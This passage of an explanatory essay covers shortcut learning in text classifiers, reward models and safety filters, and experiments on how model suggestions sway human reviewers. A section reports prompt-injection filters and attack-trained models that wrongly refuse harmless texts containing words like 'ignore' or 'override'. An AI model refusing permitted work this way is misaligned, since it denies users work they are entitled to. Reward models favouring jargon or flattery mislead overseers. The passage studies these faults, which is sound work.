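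The problem also occurs when language models write the sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could predict the labels of model-written items from the second sentence alone. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences worked better on other language models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models write in similar ways. A team that uses a second model to check the first may therefore miss a cue that both produce.

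### Reward models and safety filters

Reward models learn from people's choices between answers, so any habit in those choices can become a cue. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models trained on the same preference data, using pairs of answers that a language model had written to differ mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged every one of 100 pairs. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges on 39.4% of the pairs.

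The team then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the training examples. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had preferred the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. In the new pairs, the reward models favoured jargon far more than people did, and disagreed with them more than half the time. The models seem to have exaggerated a slight preference in the labels. The comparison shows only a correlation, however, and jargon may have gone along with other qualities that annotators liked.

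A skew in the labels isn't enough to prove a shortcut. For example, annotators had preferred the answer with a list 65.5% of the time, a much stronger skew than for jargon. But the models and the human judges disagreed on only about 15% of the list pairs, because the judges liked lists too. A preference for lists may therefore be part of what the developers intended.

The RM-Bench benchmark comes closer to a cue-breaking test. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), its hard pairs set style against quality. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on these pairs. In one run reported in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model without any correction for style chose the better answer in 87.6% of the easy pairs but only 42.0% of the hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. Style includes more than one cue, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects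 evidence that reward models typically rely on several at once.

Safety filters can also rely on the wrong cue, such as particular words. Some filters protect language models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five such filters on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, then tested them again with those words removed.

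| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged, with attack words | After removing the words |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Attack words account for more than half of ProtectAIv2's false alarms and most of PromptGuard2's, but almost none of Deepset's, which flagged nearly everything with or without them. The paper also reports that attack words raise false alarms by up to 50 percentage points, but that figure comes from comparing two different sets of prompts, so the removal test is better evidence.

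Li and colleagues found that language models that developers had trained to resist such attacks also relied on where text appeared in the prompt. They gave the models two harmless exam questions in a row. One version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones. Before the training, it had refused 4% of the second questions. Li and colleagues trace both cues to the training data, where attacks tend to repeat stock phrases and come late in the prompt. The data also lacked counterexamples, such as harmless prompts that looked like attacks.

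### What audits can and cannot establish

Audits provide solid evidence that ordinary held-out tests can fail to detect shortcuts, as they did for the horse, news and language inference classifiers. This also matters during development, when a team chooses which version to keep. Bender and colleagues note that validation accuracy is a poor guide to that choice if the validation data contain the shortcut cue.

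Audits can seldom show whether repeated correction causes shortcuts, because they start from the finished classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues could find the tag without knowing how often the developers had revised their system. The SNLI audit also covers the workers and their instructions, but those workers wrote their sentences without feedback from a model.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) compares two methods of training language models to resist prompt injection. Models trained with the first method, StruQ, wrongly refused about 70% of harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" or "override", including advice on ignoring whitespace when comparing files. To reduce false alarms, the training data for the second method, SecAlign, included harmless security documents labelled as safe. The resulting models refused only 3 to 7% of ordinary texts with those words, but 45 to 65% of texts that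 also used security terms.

The paper concludes that the extra training made the shortcut narrower instead of removing it. If so, a developer who checked only ordinary texts would think the correction had worked. But the evidence is thin, because the test used 61 harmless texts and compared two methods that differ in other ways, rather than one model before and after a correction.

Audits also provide little evidence of how common shortcuts are. Researchers tend to audit datasets that already look suspicious, as Jouaiti and Ma did after the Alzheimer's result, and audits that find nothing are probably less likely to be published. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites one of the few available counts, from earlier work on language inference. In six of ten datasets, classifiers that saw only the second sentence did better than always guessing the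 most common label. This shows how often a shortcut was available for one task, but not how many of the classifiers trained on those datasets relied on it.

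## Why repeated correction can leave a shortcut in place

People who repeatedly correct a classifier can miss a shortcut even when everyone works in good faith. Some simple arithmetic shows how.

In the forum example, the classifier flags the 100 posts that contain the minority's name, of which 90 are hateful and 10 are harmless. In each round, the political scientist reviews some of the classifier's labels and corrects those she thinks are wrong.

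### Reviews without a counterexample

The name and the intended concept give the same label on 980 of the 1,000 posts, so reviewing those posts can't show her which of the two the classifier relies on. She can only find out from the other 20, which are the 10 harmless posts with the name and the 10 hateful posts without it. These counterexamples make up a share d = 2% of the forum.

If she reviews n posts chosen at random, the chance that she sees no counterexample is

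(1 − d)^n

For d = 2%, the chance of finding every label correct is 82% for 10 posts, 36% for 50 and 5% for 150. So if she checks 50 posts, she has a better than one in three chance of seeing no errors and concluding that the classifier works.

Counterexamples can be much rarer than this. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost describe a firm that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which make up fewer than 0.1% of all pages. If the firm's classifier misses 5% of those, it wrongly passes about one hateful page for every 20,000 pages it checks. By the formula above, a reviewer would need to read about 60,000 random pages for a 95% chance of seeing one of these errors.

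A reviewer can save time by checking only the posts that the classifier flagged. On the forum, 10 of the 100 flagged posts are counterexamples, so the political scientist would almost certainly find some if she checked 50 of them. But the only errors she would see are false alarms. She might add a rule that the name alone doesn't make a post hateful, but the classifier could still miss every hateful post that doesn't contain the name.

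### Selection by confidence

Many teams choose items for review by the model's confidence. In uncertainty sampling, a person labels the items on which the model's confidence is lowest, and the model then trains on the new labels. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* tested the method in 1994 and reported that it could produce effective classifiers when only a small fraction of a large collection was labeled. The method required a training procedure that produces reasonable classifiers from very few labels. Co-DETECT similarly asks GPT-4.1 to explain only its low-confidence labels.

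A classifier that relies on the name will have low confidence on posts that misspell or abbreviate it. It will have high confidence on a harmless news item that spells the name correctly, so that item won't reach the reviewer if only low-confidence posts are selected for review. Suppose this selection cuts the share of such counterexamples in the reviewed set from 2% to 0.2%. The chance that 50 reviewed posts include none then rises from 36% to 90%.

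Researchers call such confident errors "unknown unknowns". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) attributes them to mismatches between the training data and the cases a model is later used on, and studies those caused by systematic biases in that data. Selection can also miss a whole class, or a whole group of similar items within a class, which *DEUCE* (2025) calls the "missed cluster effect". On the forum, the missed cluster might be posts that insult the minority by using a nickname.

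Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, illustrate the mechanism with a classifier for points with two features. The first feature alone determines the label, but the second usually agrees with it. The classifier learned a slanted boundary that used both features, so it was confidently wrong in a large region where the two disagreed. Selecting the points nearest the boundary mostly added points that the classifier already got right.

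Attenberg and colleagues saw a similar difference with a real hate speech classifier. The usual quality check sampled pages evenly across confidence levels, and reviewers found errors in 9% of them. The researchers then paid people to search for pages the classifier would get wrong, with higher rewards for more confident mistakes. The classifier got 27% of the submitted pages wrong, and in a quarter of these errors it had been fully confident that the page was harmless. Most errors from the usual check were on pages the classifier had scored close to its cutoff. The 27% depends on how well people searched, so it doesn't measure how common such errors are.

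Still, selecting low-confidence items (uncertainty sampling) doesn't always miss counterexamples. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues argue that counterexamples have higher uncertainty on average, although the confidence for any single item can be misleading. In their experiments with coloured digits, where colour was the cue, uncertainty sampling needed about 350 labels to reach 60% accuracy on the group of items the classifier handled worst. Random selection never reached that level. They did better by choosing whole sources of data, such as one region's photographs, on which the classifier was unsure on average, and the best version of this method needed 67 labels to reach the same accuracy.

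On real tissue slides from five hospitals, random selection needed 35 labels to reach 70% accuracy on the hospital where the model did worst, and uncertainty sampling needed 48, but only uncertainty sampling went on to reach 80%. Selection by confidence seems to hide the shortcut in some cases and expose it in others, depending on the model and the data.

### Wrong labels that the reviewer accepts

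Even when a counterexample reaches the political scientist, she may accept the classifier's label. If she does so with probability a, the share of reviewed posts that lead to a useful correction falls from d to d(1 − a), and the chance of no correction in n reviews becomes

(1 − d(1 − a))^n

With a = 0.5, the useful share is 1%. The chance that 50 reviews produce no correction rises from 36% to 61%, and she needs about 300 reviews instead of 150 to reduce that chance to 5%. If she accepts every suggested label, her reviews will never produce a correction.

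The formula assumes she is equally likely to accept any wrong label. In practice, she may be more likely to accept a wrong label when the cue misleads her too. A news item that names the minority in reporting a violent crime may look hateful to a hurried reader for the same reason the classifier flagged it.

Accepting mistakes also strengthens the cue in the data. If she reviews all 1,000 posts and accepts half of the 20 wrong labels, the name matches the recorded label on 990 posts instead of 980.

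### Scores that rise because the labels changed

Accepting the classifier's labels can also raise its score without changing the classifier. Suppose the political scientist correctly labels a harder test of 100 posts, including 30 counterexamples. The classifier agrees with her on 70. She then reconsiders the 30 disputed posts while looking at the classifier's answers, and adopts half of them. Agreement rises to 85%, although all 15 of her changes are mistakes. Only 15 counterexamples are still labeled correctly, so the test is also a weaker check on later versions.

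If agreement starts at A and she settles a share r of the disputes in the classifier's favour, agreement becomes A + r(1 − A). It would rise by the same amount if 15 of her original labels had been wrong and she had corrected them. To tell whether she corrected her own errors or adopted the classifier's, someone who has not seen the classifier's output has to label the posts.

Medical laboratories have a similar problem with discrepant analysis, in which they run a new test and a comparison test on every specimen, then use a third test to settle the cases where the two disagree. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* calculates that this method usually makes the new test look better than it is. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that the usual advice is not to use it.

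The bias can arise even when the third test is perfect. Suppose again that a classifier agrees with the original labels on 70 of 100 posts, but both are wrong about five of those. If the classifier is right about five of the 30 disputed posts, it is right about 70 in all. A flawless reviewer who examines only the disputed posts will credit it with 75, because nobody rechecks the five shared mistakes. Shared mistakes are especially likely when the cue misled both the classifier and the original labeller.

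### Picking the best of many rules

A development loop produces many candidate rules and prompts, and the team keeps those that score well. With a small test set, some will score well by luck.

Suppose a model proposes 20 useless rules, each equivalent to flipping a coin for every post. The political scientist tries them on 100 posts, half of them hateful. Each rule gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5, but the best of the 20 will typically get about 59 right, 9 percentage points better than chance. On 1,000 posts, the best would typically be only about 3 percentage points better than chance.

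Combining rules makes the problem worse. With 100 useless rules, the best would get about 62 of the 100 posts right. But if she kept all the rules that scored above 50 and let them vote, the combination would get roughly 70 right. Each of those rules happens to fit these labels slightly better than chance, and the vote adds up the small advantages. On new posts, the combination would still be right half the time.

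*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses this as an attack on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. If an entrant scores k classifiers, all fixed in advance, on n items and picks the best, the error in the reported score grows roughly with √(log k / n). The error can grow much faster, with √(k / n), if the entrant uses earlier scores to build the next classifier.

Reusing held-out data can inflate a classifier's score even when the analyst is honest. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who follows a common procedure. The data had 10,000 features and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new items. The analyst had 10,000 training items and as many held-out ones. She kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then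 combined the 500 most strongly correlated into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out items because she had already used them to choose the features.

Both papers propose ways to limit what the analyst learns from the test set. Dwork and colleagues' method compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. Blum and Hardt's method releases a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best.

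The evidence on how often this matters is mixed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that contests on Kaggle, a competition platform, frequently show significant overfitting to the reused test set. But when Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to one Kaggle contest, the differences between public scores and scores on unused items were within random variation. They suggest that entrants who only check whether a new version clearly beats the old one learn little about the test set. That contest computed its public scores from 3,600 items, so a team that revises a prompt on a few hundred, as the radiology project did, has less protection against overfitting.

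### Why a fresh test catches luck but not a shortcut

A shortcut still works on new posts from the same forum, as the forum example showed, so testing on those posts won't reveal it. That test does catch overfitting, in which a rule scores well by luck because it fits accidents of one sample.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) classifies decision rules by which tests they pass. In its example, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the training pictures, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than random guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned location instead of shape. The moons were also smaller, so counting white pixels would have worked on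 the original pictures too.

The table applies their distinction to the forum, using F1 scores and the cue-breaking test described earlier.

| Rule | Development posts | New posts from the forum | Cue-breaking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the 100 hateful posts on a memorised list | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag every post with the name | 0.9 | About 0.9 | 0 |
| Apply the intended concept correctly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

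A larger test from the same source measures the shortcut's score more precisely but doesn't lower it. The remedies for reused test sets don't lower it either. They keep the reported score close to the true score on new posts from the forum, and the shortcut's true score on those posts is about 0.9.

### Guarantees for short prompts

Language-model classifiers are partly protected against rules that fit the sample only by chance. Most teams write prompts in ordinary language, and there are far fewer short, natural prompts than possible settings of a network's weights, so an accidental fit is harder to find.

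Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, turn this idea into a limit on a prompt's error. They build on a standard result, which for a single prompt takes roughly this form:

true error ≤ error on the sample + √((log(1/P) + log(m/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of labelled examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. P is the probability a language model assigns to the prompt without using those examples. A long or unusual prompt has a low P and therefore a looser limit.

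Researchers tested a refined version of the formula on online comments that people had labelled as hate speech or not. A program revised prompts for a Gemini model over 200 steps, using about 150 to 300 examples. One run optimized only for accuracy, and another tried to lower the guaranteed limit.

| Aim of the search | Resulting prompt | Error on the sample | Error on new comments | Guaranteed limit |
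|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | A long question listing protected characteristics | 0.087 | 0.141 | 1.63 |
| A lower limit | "Is this hate speech?" | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 |

A limit above 1 is useless, since no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time. The limits differ partly because the program tried the prompts on different numbers of comments. With equal numbers, the first limit would have been 0.953. The difference in error on new comments is small enough to be due to chance.

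A guarantee of at most 47% error is weak for a yes-or-no question, and the actual error was only 11%. But the result partly addresses the worry that a rule fits the examples by luck, because it gives a reason to expect that a short prompt that works on a few hundred examples will also work on new ones from the same source.

The guarantee doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the formula assumes that new items come from the same source as the sample. The prompt "Does this post mention the minority?" is short and natural, and it would have a low error on the forum. The formula could therefore give it a good guarantee even though it misses the intended concept.

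A preference for short rules can even favour the shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the example of a learner that must decide whether two points lie exactly opposite each other on a ring. In the training data, any two connected points happened to lie opposite each other, so the simpler rule of checking whether they are connected fits perfectly. A learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with the data may choose this one, and will then fail on connected points that are not opposite each other. Similarly, telling a model to look for a name takes fewer words than defining hate speech.

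### When the loop removes the shortcut

Repeated correction can work when later rounds include new counterexamples. By the same arithmetic, if the political scientist reviews 50 new, randomly chosen posts in each of six rounds, the chance that she never sees a counterexample is only 0.2%. Even if she accepts half of the wrong labels, the chance that she makes no useful correction is about 5%. Reviewing the same 50 posts six times would add little.

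Labelling the examples on which a model is least confident can speed up correction if the model recognises both the cue and the concept, because a conflict between them may then lower its confidence. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, 95% of which had the matching background. The study used an image model already trained on a large general collection, and repeatedly added labels for the pictures on which the model was least confident. This method selected far more birds on the wrong background than random selection would have.

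Final average accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than with random selection, and accuracy on the mismatched pictures was 25 points higher. Matching random selection's final accuracy took only a fifth as many labels. The gain was only 2 points on unedited photographs, in which trees and buildings were cues for whether a person was present.

Models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing uncertain pictures, and some did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that the pretrained models' representations separated both bird type and background much more clearly, which may be why these models were uncertain about pictures where the two conflicted. Today's language models have had far more general training, so their low-confidence items may also include many counterexamples. But these experiments retrained image models, so they don't show what happens when a person revises a codebook.

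Finding counterexamples doesn't remove a shortcut if the next version of the classifier doesn't learn from them. In *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Chew and Wang (2026) started with 4,500 labelled items and added 500 more in batches of 100. On average, counterexamples made up 35.8% of the batches chosen by low confidence and 3.6% of those chosen at random. On pictures that paired a digit with an object, low-confidence selection raised accuracy on counterexamples from 25.4% to 40.6%. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, that accuracy was 40.3% with low-confidence selection and 40.1% with random selection, so the classifier still mislabelled most counterexamples either way.

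Chew and Wang give two reasons why added counterexamples may have little effect. The 500 new items are a tenth of the final training data, so the older items dominate what the model learns. A large network can also memorise the new items while still using the cue for everything else. When they changed the training method so that each new batch influenced how the model learned from the older data, accuracy on CivilComments rose to 58.0% with low-confidence selection. The chosen comments apparently contained useful information that ordinary retraining did not use.

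A correction to a codebook can have a larger effect than one more training example. If the political scientist writes that naming a group does not by itself make a post hateful, the model can apply that rule to every post in the next round. If she writes only that crime reports naming the minority are harmless, she corrects the labels for one kind of post and leaves the shortcut in place for others. Such narrow rules can accumulate.

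A team can also ask people to look for counterexamples. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law show crowd workers simple rules that summarise a model's confident predictions, and challenge them to produce cases that break the rules. On the forum, such a rule might be "posts containing this name are hateful", and a worker could disprove it with a street festival announcement containing the name.

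## Experiments on people who review and correct a model

In the forum example, the political scientist was assumed to accept half of the classifier's wrong labels. Experiments on real reviewers show how strongly a model's suggestions can influence them and how their standards change as they work.

### Suggestions that change the reference labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 crowd workers, who produced over 7,000 annotations of recorded community conversations. The main dataset was 200 quotes from New York discussions about Covid-19 and vaccination. The codebook had 20 labels, and a quote could have more than one. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

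The control group saw only the quote. A second group also saw labels from GPT-4 under the heading "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same labels under "Suggested tags from AI". The fourth group's form had GPT-4's labels already highlighted. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

The suggestions didn't save time. People in the New York control group took 54 seconds per quote on average, and those given GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds. The groups with suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the difference. People in these groups felt they understood the task better and were more confident in their answers, but they did no better on the test questions hidden among the quotes.

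Showing people GPT-4's suggested labels raised the share of them in the crowd's majority labels from 40% to between 81 and 87%, whether or not people knew that the suggestions came from an AI. The share that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted the suggestions in advance.

The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 labels against two sets of reference labels, one from the control group and one from people who had seen the suggestions as text.

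| Label | F1 against unaided people | F1 against people who saw suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Stress, fear and uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The score for "health education and support" rose by 0.56, the largest gain for any label. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. This kind of increase is expected from the arithmetic of changing labels, and it occurred here even though five people had reviewed every quote.

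GPT-4's suggestions would also have changed what a researcher concluded about the community. People who worked without the suggestions applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four quotes, making it the rarest personal reason for getting vaccinated. People who saw them applied it to 19 quotes, making it tied for second most common.

The experiment doesn't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. The task was subjective, and unaided workers in a preliminary test had agreed only weakly to moderately. Some suggestions may have reminded people of labels they had overlooked. But labels from people who have seen a model's answers aren't an independent check on that model. Agreement among those people isn't good evidence that the labels are right either, because they all saw the same suggestions.

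A second model might not have revealed the problem, because GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (F1 of 0.62) than either agreed with unaided people. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the models may have interpreted some labels differently from the crowd.

This experiment tested a single round of label review, which is often also when a team creates its test set. The reviewers were crowd workers with no connection to the communities, and the researchers note that specialists might be harder to influence.

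### Experts who worked from a model's list

A small earlier study suggests that experts are also prone to anchoring. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to interview transcripts about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions, choosing from 20 topics for each paragraph. Average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them.

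All four experts agreed with GPT-4 more when they had its suggestions, but the size of the change varied. One expert's agreement rose from 29.0% to 84.4%, while another's rose only from 59.6% to 62.2%. Some of this variation may come from the transcripts, since no expert labelled the same transcript twice. The reported p-value is extremely small, but the test treats the 176 paragraphs in each setting as independent, although only four people labelled them. The study is better evidence that anchoring can affect experts than of how strong the effect is.

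Unlike the crowd workers, the experts saved a lot of time. They read 96 words a minute unaided and 225 with suggestions, not counting one expert whose work was interrupted.

Before assigning topics, the experts drew up the list, a step much like writing a codebook. Two started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics, and the other two started from nothing. Those with GPT-4's list mostly merged or removed its topics and ended up with 12, while the others produced 27.

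The four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4's list had missed entirely. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended even though it came up in few paragraphs. Each group had only two people, so the difference could reflect how those people like to work. Still, it suggests that people reviewing a codebook drafted by a model can easily remove bad rules but may overlook missing ones, because noticing those requires thinking about the data independently.

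### Students who corrected many suggestions

An earlier study found that reviewers without special training could remain critical of suggested labels. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 social science students to label whether tweets supported government measures against the pandemic, opposed them, commented on them neutrally or had nothing to do with them.

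One group of seven students worked unaided. A second saw suggestions from a German version of BERT trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. The third saw the same model's suggestions at first, but in the second round each student saw suggestions from a model retrained on that student's own labels.

On 60 tweets with expert labels, the unaided group was right 71% of the time, the second group 91% and the third 83%. But the suggestions for those tweets were right 97% of the time in the second group and 94% in the third. The tweets came from the 200 that the researchers had used to develop the model, which probably explains why its suggestions were so accurate. On tweets held out from training, the model was right only 68% of the time. The test therefore shows that students benefit from good suggestions, but it included too few bad ones to show much about how students handle them.

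The students' work on new tweets is more informative. Students in both groups with suggestions accepted about 70% of them, and the share stayed stable from the first round to the second. Students in the second group changed 99 suggestions from "comment" to "unrelated". One such tweet reported that the fashion model Naomi Campbell had taken special protective measures on a trip by wearing a protective suit. The researchers attribute such errors to cue words like "measures", which misled the classifier but not the students.

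This is the best sign in these experiments that reviewers can catch errors caused by a cue. But the researchers identified the cue by reading examples afterwards and didn't count how often it misled the model. They also had no independent labels for the new tweets, so they could count the suggestions that students rejected but not the wrong ones that students accepted.

The label totals are consistent with the model having some influence on the students. Unaided students labelled 34.6% of their tweets "comment", while students who received suggestions from the original model used it for 41.5%. The model suggested "comment" too often, so the students may have followed it. But the experts had used the label for 44.5% of their tweets, so the suggestions may also have helped students apply the guidelines correctly.

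In the third group, each student's labels changed the model's later suggestions, which made the process a small version of the development loop. Beck and colleagues found no general increase in acceptance of the suggestions, but students differed widely. One student accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted. The student who accepted the most had a model that had changed relatively little.

The researchers excluded another student in this group, one who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. Excluding the student makes sense for producing a clean dataset, but a real project may have similar reviewers, who would mostly feed the model's own labels back into its training data.

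The students may have resisted suggestions better than the crowd workers because they had an easier task. They chose one of four labels, and many of the model's errors were obvious. The New York codebook had 20 labels with vaguer boundaries, so more of the suggestions would have seemed plausible.

### What makes reviewers accept errors

Tasks with clear right answers make it easier to tell bad suggestions from helpful ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. They randomly varied whether people had to correct the values they rejected and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

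People who had to supply the correct value made fewer corrections and accepted more errors, probably because accepting a suggestion took less effort than correcting it. The bonus had no consistent effect. A development loop often has the same imbalance in effort, because a reviewer can accept a proposed rule with one click but has to think about how to rewrite it.

People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age or other demographic characteristics did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers measured these attitudes about a week before the task, so the task can't have caused them. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

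Some projects avoid anchoring by delaying the model's suggestions. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels texts in several languages, annotators see the model's output only after making their own first judgement. The output still helped them find mistakes. For example, they had missed that an Italian speaker who says "this doesn't look vegetarian!" may well be a vegetarian. Their first labels also provide an independent record, although making them takes as much work as labelling without a model.

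### Revising a prompt without independent labels

The experiments above mostly tested how people review labels. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested whether people can improve a classifier's instructions over several rounds when they have no independent labels to measure progress against.

The 20 participants were mostly graduate students who knew language models well but had little experience of labelling large datasets. Each participant wrote prompts telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets about Covid-19 on a five-point scale, aiming to match their own judgement. After GPT-4o had labelled a sample, the participant reviewed the results, changed the rules or added examples, and ran it again on a new sample.

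Each participant revised their prompt at least four times. At the end of the session, each participant labelled 50 other tweets by hand, and the researchers scored every version of their prompt against those labels.

| Group | Improved after four revisions | Mean accuracy, first prompt | Mean accuracy, fourth revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 9 of 20 | 0.542 | 0.553 |
| 50 tweets per round | 6 of 10 | 0.520 | 0.536 |
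| 10 tweets per round | 3 of 10 | 0.564 | 0.570 |
| Saw the model's explanations | 2 of 8 | 0.590 | 0.563 |
| Saw no explanations | 7 of 12 | 0.510 | 0.547 |

Accuracy rose for nine people's prompts, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. Average accuracy rose by about half a tweet out of 50. The average squared error, which penalises a rating more the further it is from the participant's, rose slightly from 0.782 to 0.810. The revisions therefore made little difference on average, and participants had no reliable way to tell whether their prompts were improving.

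Reviewing more tweets seemed to help, which would make sense if it showed people more of the model's mistakes. But if the number of tweets had no effect, a difference at least as large as 6 out of 10 versus 3 out of 10 would still occur by chance more than a third of the time.

More surprisingly, participants who saw GPT-4o's reasons for its labels improved less often than those who didn't. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. The comparison also wasn't fully randomized, because the researchers counted two participants who turned off or never used the explanations in the group that didn't see them.

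The group with explanations also started with a higher score, so it had less room to improve. He and colleagues point out that participants wrote their first prompts before seeing any explanations. However, those prompts were scored against the labels from the end of the session. If the explanations had moved participants' judgement closer to GPT-4o's, their final labels would also have matched its output from the first prompt better. The first prompt would then look more accurate, and later revisions would seem to have helped less.

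There is some evidence that a model can influence how its reviewers label. Average agreement between participants' final labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.333 among people who had seen explanations and 0.193 among the others. People who saw explanations also changed their rules less from one round to the next. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations led people to adapt to the model rather than adapt the model to their own preferences. If so, the model can influence a reviewer's labels even when its suggestions are no longer on the screen.

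All participants gave their final labels after working with GPT-4o's output for an hour or more, so those labels weren't strictly independent. A better test would have collected the labels before the session, though it would have missed anything participants learned about their own preferences.

People may also find it harder to improve a prompt when the subject is unfamiliar. In a pilot session, He and colleagues asked one participant to review labels for passages from scientific abstracts. The participant agreed with nearly all of them and suggested no further changes. The researchers thought the texts might be too specialised for most people to judge, so they switched to tweets.

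### Standards that change during the work

A person's final labels may differ from their first ones because they changed their mind about the task. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They observed it in nine software practitioners testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automatic checks for a language model's output.

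Participants checked how well a model had extracted names and other entities from 100 tweets. They graded outputs as good or bad, and wrote their own criteria or edited ones that GPT-4 had proposed. EvalGen then generated several checks for each criterion and kept those that best matched each participant's grades.

While grading, participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of error, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. For example, two participants had a rule that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output that included other entities. After seeing that many outputs contained a mix, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

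This change could be learning or error. The participants may have realised that their rule was stricter than they needed, or they may have lowered their standard because the model kept failing to meet it. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes kept the hash sign when it extracted a name from a hashtag and sometimes dropped it, and had to decide for the first time which was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. This looks more like learning, because the original criterion didn't cover the hash sign.

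Refusing to change a standard can also cause errors. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. EvalGen would then have looked for checks that matched a standard the participant no longer held.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully specify their criteria before they see outputs. They observed a set of sessions, so their study shows how criteria drift but not how common this is or how often it makes standards worse. Later work with domain experts and lay users, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), also found that criteria changed when people read outputs. It raises the question of how much of this is a real change of standards and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw.

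The same uncertainty arises in the forum example. Suppose the political scientist reads a post that quotes an insult to condemn it, and realises that her codebook doesn't cover quotations. Adding a rule for them would bring the codebook closer to her concept. But if the classifier keeps flagging angry posts that mention the minority, and she gradually decides that these are hateful after all, the cue may have changed her definition.

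As with disputed labels, someone who hasn't seen the classifier's output could help her tell the two cases apart. If she changes the codebook, she should apply the new rule to the posts she has already labelled. Otherwise, the data will contain two definitions of hate speech.

### Drift over months

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that standards can also change over a much longer period. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and choose the better one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. They included only models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024, so changes in the votes couldn't come from updates to the models.

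For the same pairs of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose by 2.30 points a month when the same voter judged the same pair again, so the arrival of visitors who were harder to please seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may have been several people, but the result was similar across languages and types of model.

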